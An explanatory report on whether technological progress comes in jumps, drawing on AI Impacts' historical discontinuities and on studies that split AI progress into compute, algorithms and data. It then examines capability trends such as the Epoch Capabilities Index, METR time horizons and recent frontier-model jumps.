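The *Great Eastern* was an iron steamship with a capacity of 22,990 tons by the measure then in use. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so its *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest ships, which had been about as big as the largest civilian ones. Between 1637 and 1855, the navy's record rose from 1,522 to 3,853 tons, or about 0.43% a year. At that rate, ships would have taken another 419 years to reach 22,990 tons. The *Great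 Eastern* reached it in three, which put it 416 years ahead of the trend. The same calculation with the ship's weight gives 407 years.

AI Impacts normally assumes that a trend is either a straight line or steady percentage growth. But the percentage growth of naval ships had been speeding up, and a hyperbola fits them better:

tonnage = 1 / (c × year + d)^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants chosen to fit the data. On this hyperbola, each doubling in size takes an eighth as long as the one before, and the predicted ship size becomes infinite in about 1869. A ship launched in 1858 could therefore be at most 11 years early, and the *Great Eastern* comes out 11 years early by tonnage and 13 by weight. The Royal Navy's ships made eleven jumps of ten years or more in tonnage on the usual assumptions, but none on the hyperbola.

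Neither curve is a good guide. Steady growth of 0.43% leaves out an acceleration that was visible by the 1850s. On the hyperbola, almost any ship of that decade, however enormous, counts as nearly on time, and the curve also soon failed as a forecast. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere put the jump at 41 years by counting the years until someone built a longer ship, in 1899. That figure does not depend on either curve, but it partly reflects weak demand. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years until its owners sold it.

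Sempere found a similar problem with records for travelling round the world. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit, the first human spaceflight, was one year ahead of the trend in hours saved but 27.5 years ahead of the trend in percentage of time saved. AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity is ten years, so the orbit counts as one only when measured by percentage of time saved.

Korzekwa recounts that the AI Impacts team did not fully agree on what it was measuring. Describing how a technology progressed is different from working out what a forecaster at the time would have predicted. The second task is more useful for judging how surprising an advance was, but nobody can be sure what a sensible person would have forecast for explosives in 1935.

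### From striking cases to a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. The researchers had asked for abrupt cases and paid for good ones, so the share among technologies in general is probably lower, but nobody knows by how much. AI Impacts calls its result a loose upper bound. The group may also have missed jumps in some trends because it studied them for only short periods.

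Sempere (2020) tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about sudden progress. Sempere read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had shown a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 (24%) had "big" discontinuities, including aviation, printing, radar and transistors. Sempere guessed that a third of those twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%, and rounded this to 10%.

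The 24% and the 32% measure different things. AI Impacts counted individual trends, required numerical data and excluded unclear cases, while Sempere counted whole technologies and relied on judgement. For example, AI Impacts found a jump in book production around the time of the printing press, but didn't count it as robust because the figures were fifty or a hundred years apart and too noisy. Sempere counted printing as a big discontinuity and thought it absurd to exclude the fall in book prices for lack of clear data.

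A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had studied eight of Sempere's 50 technologies, including seven that Sempere had rated as probably big jumps. It had found large, robust jumps in three. If the same proportion held for all twelve technologies with that rating, about five of the 50 would have such jumps, which is close to Sempere's rounded figure. The researcher added that a broad field such as robotics contains many separate trends, so at least one of them may well jump even if jumps are rare. The chance of a jump in a single measure chosen in advance is therefore probably well below 10%.

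### Where the jumps came from

Sixteen of AI Impacts' trends tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Designers can often push one feature to an extreme by giving up others. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but its payload was small and it could hit nothing smaller than a city. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but that nobody had wanted one.

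Four of the ten events were faster ways to cross the Atlantic. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the best ocean liner in 1909, but only for hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes gained speed and range for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record. Then the record jumped when Alcock and Brown flew across at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks an observer who had followed rocket speeds could likewise have predicted the missile jump of 1957. This is a reason for anyone trying to foresee an upset to follow methods that are still well below the record but improving faster than the leading one.

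Other jumps followed discoveries in basic science. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that reached roughly that limit, and a related material passed 90 kelvin the next year. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and then began to rise by 5.7 kelvin a year. Of the 38 trends, 15 had at least one such change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, more fast progress is likely to follow a jump.

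AI Impacts did not sort the events by whether newcomers or established organisations produced them. Governments or public bodies were behind five of the ten, and the Manhattan Project alone cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Brunel was already a famous shipbuilder. Field was the closest to an outsider, having made his money in paper before he set out to send messages faster than the mail ships. In the notes to *A prior for technological discontinuities*, published as *Added techprior database* (2020), Sempere credits the Wright brothers with the jump in aviation, Marconi with the first in radio and Ford with the one in car production, but attributes radar to wartime research in several countries. The record includes both newcomers and powerful incumbents, and it is too small and selective to show which is more likely to produce the next jump.

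### From ships and cables to AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. One argument for expecting a jump in its development is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, so whoever finds it will leap ahead. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* replies that people have discovered many simple ideas before, and large jumps were still rare. AI Impacts found no convincing reason to expect AI to be an exception, though it considers the question open. Neither of the two AI trends in its historical study, chess programs and image recognition, contained a jump of ten years. Sempere raised the estimate for AI from 10% to 30%, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3 might have been a jump, but admitted having no principled method for the adjustment.

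The historical rate is also hard to apply to AI. AI Impacts found that large, robust jumps occurred on average about once per thousand years of a trend, and made up 1.4% of new data points. These two figures are roughly compatible for ships and bridges, where decades could pass between records, but they give very different estimates for AI. The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed nine times in a little over three years, which implies at least nine new records. If each of nine records had a 1.4% chance of being a large jump, the chance of at least one would be about 12%. At a rate of one jump per thousand years, the chance over the same period would be about 0.3%.

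Measuring jumps in years creates another problem, because the same improvement equals fewer years on a faster trend. The *Great Eastern* was six times the size of earlier ships, which put it centuries ahead of the trend because naval ships had grown so slowly. On Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In 2020 a commenter on Sempere's article imagined a secret American AI project costing a trillion dollars, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Computing power for AI was growing so fast that even this project would have been slightly less than four years ahead.

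A newcomer could take the lead with much less than a ten-year jump. In August 2026, the record was five points ahead of the closest challenger, or about four months of progress on Epoch's trend line. AI Impacts' count would not include a gain that small, so the rarity of its hundred-year jumps is weak evidence that today's leaders are safe.

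## Has AI advanced through more computing power or through new ideas?

Developers can improve a model by using more compute or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. They have usually done both at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Compute is easier to measure, and in the largest training runs it has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

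Researchers compare new ideas with added computing power by estimating how much compute an idea saves. If the old method needs 300 units of compute to reach some level of performance and the new one needs 100, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. A developer that adopts it can reach the same performance with less compute or, more often, use the saved compute to build a better model.

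### The estimate of 22,000

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted scaling laws in which better methods act like extra compute, and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), so efficiency rose about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, efficiency rises 22,000-fold in a little under ten years, which is the figure usually given for the whole period.

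Even so, they concluded that compute had mattered more. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, their summary of the work, attributes 60–95% of the improvement to more compute and data and 5–40% to better algorithms.

The method has a serious weakness because compute and ideas grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically, and because the calculation assumes that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could badly distort the result. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 paper, accepted that the objection might be devastating and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. The estimate also doesn't identify which ideas produced the 22,000.

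### Most changes gave less than a factor of two

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those ideas, starting with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the design behind today's language models. It relates each token in a passage directly to the tokens before it.

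The researchers ran ablation experiments, in which they changed one component at a time, retrained the model and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same prediction error.

| Newer choice, compared with an older one | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals inside the network before each layer's main calculation, not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, not plain gradient descent, as the rule for adjusting weights | 1.67 |
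| Rotary, not sinusoidal, encoding of token positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, not GeLU, as the function inside the network's artificial neurons | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for how fast the weights change | Under 1.05 |

Even these small gains overstate the total improvement when multiplied together. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with older versions of four components. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare testing components separately to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, and the test would then exaggerate how much engines alone have improved.

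Some changes also have benefits that don't reduce the number of operations needed, so these benefits don't count as compute-equivalent gains. Several changes in the table make training more stable, so a long and expensive run is less likely to fail. FlashAttention, another widely used technique, makes the same operations run faster on real chips.

### The transformer's advantage grows with scale

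Before the transformer, the leading language models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text and fitted a curve to each:

error = 1.9 + A / C^α

Here C is training compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is the error that even a perfect model would make on this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 19% of the transformer's avoidable error and 14% of the LSTM's. The LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times the compute to achieve the same 19% reduction. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute.

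| Point of comparison | Compute an LSTM needs, relative to a transformer |
|---|---|
| Error of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10^15 operations | 7.9 times |
| Error of 4.4 | 29 times |
| Typical compute of notable models in 2017 | About 77 times |
| Typical compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations | 352 times |

(The last figure assumes that developers divided their compute between model size and data in the way that was standard before 2022.)

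The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with the compute used. Most later refinements don't seem to depend on scale in this way. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's, so the changes made since 2017 save roughly the same proportion of compute at any size.

### How to divide a budget between model size and data

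A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens of text. In 2022 Hoffmann's team at DeepMind, whose scaling formula appears in the first section, found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. They demonstrated this with a model named Chinchilla, and researchers now call the two rules Kaplan scaling and Chinchilla scaling.

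Kaplan's team went wrong partly because they tested small models. They also left out some parameters when measuring model size and used the same warm-up period for every run.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much extra compute a developer would use by following Kaplan's rule if Hoffmann's formula is right. With 1.3 × 10^22 operations, Kaplan's rule calls for about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while Hoffmann's formula calls for about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. A developer using Hoffmann's formula can reach the same error with 3.7 times less compute. The two rules perform almost equally well at 10^20 operations, and the gap widens above that, so this too is a scale-dependent improvement. It is unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule, and the 3.7-fold reduction applies only to those that did.

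### What "88%" means

Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360, made up of three factors:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Kaplan to Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Most of the last factor comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. For these models, the researchers used a twofold gain taken from other studies.

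They credit the transformer and Chinchilla scaling with 88% of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale by counting doublings of efficiency. Efficiency doubled 11.7 times in all, with 8.5 doublings from the transformer, 1.9 from Chinchilla scaling and 1.4 from all other changes. Because the gains multiply, the share looks different in raw factors. The two ideas together give a factor of about 1,309, which is only 39% of the total of 3,360. A developer with every other improvement but neither of these two would have been only 2.6 times as efficient as in 2012.

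The 88% is also a share of only what the researchers could reconstruct. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the older estimate of 22,000, a gap of 2.7 doublings. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens or many small unrecorded tricks might explain the gap, or the older estimate might be too high.

The calculation also relies on small experiments. The final runs took three days on eight graphics processors, and the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. The researchers then extrapolated the curves to more than ten thousand times as much compute. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% up or down, while holding the measured results at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling still accounted for most of the progress throughout. Researchers have also spent far more effort on tuning transformers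 than on working out how best to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The general finding that a few large ideas contributed more than many small ones seems much more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

A scale-dependent idea also makes the measured speed of progress depend on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that discovers nothing new and trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with more compute each time. Its efficiency rises about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

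### What separates the best models from the rest

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared models that companies and researchers actually released. (Neil Thompson of MIT is an author of all three papers, so they don't come from fully separate groups.) The data cover 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The regression is

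ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(c) + period + developer + model

where y is the score after a correction for lucky guesses and c is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which makes a gain near the top of the scale count for more than the same gain in the middle. The period term captures methods that improved for everyone, and the developer term captures what one company does better than others with the same compute. The model term is whatever remains. According to the equation, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

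Dividing any of the other terms by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts that term into an equivalent multiple of compute. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first and last periods, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

Developers differed by much more. Nvidia was about 61 times as efficient as the typical small developer, Microsoft 60 times and DeepSeek 2.3 times. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are about 10 and 9 times, but they are so uncertain that the two companies may have had no advantage. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

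Some of this efficiency may come from larger models. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and Anson Ho notes that the usual figures leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Mertens and colleagues count such "teacher" models as part of a company's secret sauce.

At the top, compute dominated. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. By the paper's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute. Compute accounted for 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's. (This 88% has nothing to do with the 88% in Gundlach's paper.) These shares depend partly on the choice of baseline, because the regression sets the period term to zero for the earliest models. The changes in log-odds avoid that problem:

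| Source of the change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the actual one. The negative figure means GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

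Below the frontier, by contrast, the least compute that any major developer needed to reach a score of about 15% fell 50-fold. Companies' own methods and shared progress contributed about equally to that fall.

Most of these results rest on one test, although a mathematics test gave similar results, with compute's share at 75% for the first top model and 73% for the last. The data stop in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models. The compute figures are based on parameters and training tokens, nearly all from pre-training, so they leave out reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while answering.

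The compute figures for several important private models, including GPT-4.5, are outsiders' estimates. The paper uses about 4 × 10^27 operations for GPT-4.5, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26. If the true figure were ten times smaller, compute would still account for roughly 2.1 of the 2.5 points. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute was estimated, and compute remained the main driver.

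### Why both findings can be true

Gundlach and colleagues trace most efficiency gains to two ideas, while Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains the performance of the best models. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies start at different dates. Gundlach's comparison starts with the LSTMs of 2012. By late 2022, when Mertens's data begin, almost every serious developer used transformers, so transformers can't explain why one of their models beats another.

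However, the regression includes the benefit of an older idea, the transformer, in the return on compute, because a transformer gets more out of each extra unit of compute than an LSTM does. If developers had still been using LSTMs, the 0.79 in the equation would probably have been smaller.

A few ideas mattered a great deal, but mainly to developers that could afford large training runs. On Gundlach's figures, the transformer made training 7.9 times more efficient at 10^15 operations and 352 times more efficient at 10^22. For a developer that stayed at 10^16 operations, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 might have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than hardware improved over about the same time.

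Progress in algorithms would therefore also have looked slower without the growth in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the two cases using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, which ran to 2025. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did, but would have doubled about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 operations. Nearly all of the improvement at fixed compute would still have come from the transformer.

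### How a major idea can look minor

Researchers usually test new ideas in small runs. If an idea had the same scaling advantage as the transformer but only broke even with the old method at 10^15 operations, a researcher who tested it at that scale would see no benefit and might drop it. At 10^22 operations, it would be more than 400 times as compute-efficient as the old method. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some methods might hurt performance in small models but improve it in large ones.

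Mixture-of-experts models may be an example of an underrated idea. Gundlach and colleagues assigned them a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites two later studies, which found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and a twentyfold gain at 10^20. Their estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain increases with compute.

Small tests can also make an idea look more useful than it will be at large scale. Forethought also cites a paper on data filtering, which means discarding low-quality text before training. Filtering helped small models, but its value fell as compute grew, and with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training at OpenAI, has said that many ideas that look good at small scale stop looking good at large scale. Testing an idea at several sizes can show whether its advantage grows or shrinks, but this takes much more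 compute than a single small run.

### Better data

Training text also contributes to progress, and neither algorithms nor compute fully covers it. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported an experiment in which Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained models with different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. Better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Combining the newest recipe with the newest data improved it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two factors would suggest, much as Gundlach found with components.

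The experiment probably understates what the recipes achieved at the frontier. Patel and Han argue that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by preventing crashes and memory shortages. Careful selection of text may also matter more for small models, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. The experiment used ten fairly easy benchmarks and did not test synthetic data, which is text generated by other models.

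### Reasoning models and newer estimates

Reasoning models are the largest recent change that the papers above leave out. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025), estimates how much extra pre-training compute would have produced the same gains. Ho and Berg used OpenAI's earlier models to work out how scores rise with pre-training compute, then estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Across the tests and models they examined, the gain was typically equivalent to around 10 times as much compute, with a range from 1 to 100 times. They thought the reasoning training itself had probably added less than 20% to the cost of training.

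The gain required more computation, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much text with its extended reasoning switched on. By a rough calculation, the new training and the longer answers contributed about equally to the gain. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and scores barely changed on one that involves guessing where a photograph was taken.

Nobody has measured whether reasoning training is scale-dependent, as the transformer is. Forethought thinks it likely is, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and small models seem to stop improving earlier.

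Mertens's data end in March 2025, and the frontier later advanced without a bigger training run. A September 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 was still clearly more capable than GPT-4.5. We therefore can't assume that the finding that compute explains 88% of frontier performance also applies to reasoning models.

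Several newer estimates of overall efficiency include at least some post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how much less compute each year's models needed for a given capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses only the model that reached each capability level with the least compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates and relies most on the decline in compute needed to run open-weight models at a fixed level of performance.

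| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Pre-training in small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, extrapolated, 2012–2023 | About 2.1 times |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run a model | About 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 2.8 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Best models of each date, with some post-training | About 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
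| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess | All training, including reasoning | About 10 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach a given level | About 60 times |

The highest figure is for catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier because a follower can learn from a stronger model's outputs and knows the goal is reachable. The other figures still differ too much to settle on one number. Ho said his own best guess might change from day to day.

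The most direct recent evidence concerns METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that better algorithms produced 46% of its growth and more compute produced the rest, and uses a range of 31% to 71% for the algorithms' share to allow for uncertainty. A roughly even split seems plausible, but it assumes that the two contributions can be separated. If reasoning training also depends on scale, some of the growth credited to algorithms would not have happened without the extra compute.

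## Have AI capabilities risen smoothly or in jumps?

The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has followed two nearly straight lines. It rose by about 6 points a year with non-reasoning models (GPT-4 to GPT-4.5) and by about 14 with reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI fitted both lines to the index as it stood on September 1, 2026.

Progress along the steeper line was very even. Thirteen reasoning models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and none scored more than 2.2 points above or below the line, a gap equal to less than two months of progress. The fit is close partly because Epoch fitted the line to the same thirteen scores. But the models came from three companies with their own methods and release dates, so their scores could easily have scattered more.

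### Testing for a change of pace

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted them to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs.

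A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. They fitted it to the early data, checked it against later scores, added one more data point and repeated the process. The main test was the average error over the following six months.

On every measure except WeirdML, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. However, several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted individual measures about as well. The data therefore don't show whether the pace changed once or is still increasing, and the two possibilities give quite different forecasts for 2027.

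The date of the change is uncertain too. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 on the ECI, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and to October 2024 on METR's time horizon. Developers were also expanding reinforcement learning and letting models use more compute per answer around that time, so the term "reasoning models" covers several overlapping changes.

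A single straight line fitted the WeirdML scores best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The analysis could also have missed a change in the trend, because only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models. The three measures on which progress sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may have accelerated much less on other kinds of work.

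### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures a model's time horizon. Its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model succeeds half the time on tasks of length h. If h is four hours and β is 1, for instance, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

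Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) found the same doubling time for the whole period after revising its set of tasks and recalculating the newer models' horizons. Recent growth has been faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The ECI implies a similar pace. If five points correspond to one doubling, as they did when Epoch launched the index, then 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, compared with every ten months at the old rate of 6 points a year.

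The measurements are less reliable for longer tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, and it found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

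### The size of two jumps

OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, on September 12, 2024. It scored 136.6 on the September 2026 values, 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of June 2024. At the old rate of about 6.4 points a year, that gain would have taken just over twelve months. It took less than three, so o1-mini came almost ten months earlier than the old rate implied.

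The estimate of almost ten months depends on the starting point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about a point below the trend line, so part of the gain was catching up, and o1-mini was about eight months ahead of the line itself. The score for o1-mini is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 133.0 to 138.0, so the first estimate could be anywhere from three months to twelve.

The same calculation works for Claude Fable 5.2's record in November 2026:

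| | o1-mini | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 136.6 | 174 |
| Earlier trend on the release date | 132.6 | 167.9 |
| Points above the trend | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Earlier rate, points a year | 6.4 | 14.2 |
| Progress ahead of the trend | About 8 months | About 5 months |

Fable's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra amounts to a little over four months of progress, minus the weeks since Astra's release. The jump was larger than o1-mini's in points, but smaller in months because the trend had become much steeper.

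The range that Epoch's trend implied for a new record ended at 173.9, and Fable's score was right at that limit. Epoch changed its scoring method that month, so the score and the trend aren't on exactly the same scale, and a one-point difference could put Fable comfortably inside the range or clearly outside it. Bogaart and colleagues also put Fable above the trend, but cautioned that it was a single data point. GPT-6.2 Astra soon reached about the same level, so Fable's score is less likely to have been a fluke.

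Neither jump is close to the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. But o1-mini marked the start of a much steeper trend. If the non-reasoning line had continued, it would have reached about 146 by November 2026, while the reasoning line reached 168. Less than 5 of those 22 points come from the initial gap between the lines, and the rest come from two years of faster progress.

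This was hard to see at the time. Even with hindsight, o1-mini's score falls inside the range that Epoch calculates for the next non-reasoning model, and only the full o1 three months later was clearly outside it. Nobody can yet tell whether Fable 5.2 will turn out to be another change of slope. METR thinks progress may already have sped up: the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

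### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but didn't release it to the public. The company calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes private benchmarks, so its scores don't match Epoch's. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models. That trend rose 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement and was only 1.0 point above the trend.

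Anthropic also estimated that its rate of progress had risen 1.9-fold if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.3-fold if it began with Opus 4.6. The larger figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, because that model came only two months after Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.7 returned to the trend, but Mythos's higher score may not have been a fluke. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was larger than any Opus, and a larger model should be above a trend drawn through smaller ones. On this view, size and time explain the score, but learning to make such a large model useful was in effect a break in the trend. Anthropic attributed the advance to human researchers and kept the details secret, so outsiders can't check how much came from size and how much from a new method.

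People also disagreed about which trend to compare Mythos with. The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale and concluded that Mythos had broken Anthropic's trend but not the industry's. Earlier Claude models had usually scored well below OpenAI's models, while Mythos scored slightly above them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the conversion was meaningful. Mowshowitz thought it was, but preferred to compare Mythos with earlier Claude models. Those models had particular weaknesses on the index, which Mythos presumably shared, yet it scored well.

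Epoch's later public scores fit Naam's description, because Anthropic made a sharp jump while the industry's record score rose at its usual pace. From August 2025 to May 2026, each new Claude Opus scored between two and six points below the industry's trend line. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, half a point above the line and almost five points above Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released twelve days earlier.

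### What a smooth index leaves out

At any moment, scores on some of the ECI's benchmarks are near the maximum, others have barely begun to rise, and a few are rising quickly. When one benchmark saturates, scores on another are usually starting to rise, so the combined score rises steadily even if models go from failing to succeeding on each benchmark in a short time.

Steady progress can look like a sudden jump on a test. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted by Mowshowitz, imagines an AI that starts with an IQ of 100 and gains one point a year. On a test made up only of tasks that need an IQ of 120, it scores zero for almost twenty years and then suddenly gets everything right. Alexander was replying to people who saw Mythos's skill at hacking as a sudden leap, but scores on CyBench, a test of hacking skills, had climbed from 17% to 100% over eighteen months.

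Mowshowitz accepted the point about graphs but replied that the tasks that matter sometimes require a certain level of ability. An attacker who completes only nine-tenths of a break-in, for example, has still failed. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos became the first model to finish every step of a long simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It got stuck on another simulation, Cooling Tower.

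Video games have similar thresholds. Mantell and Stewart reported in October 2026 that in six months the best models had gone from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Progress can also be uneven within a single release. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Fable 5.2 barely beat Claude Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks but scored much higher on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete paid freelance projects.

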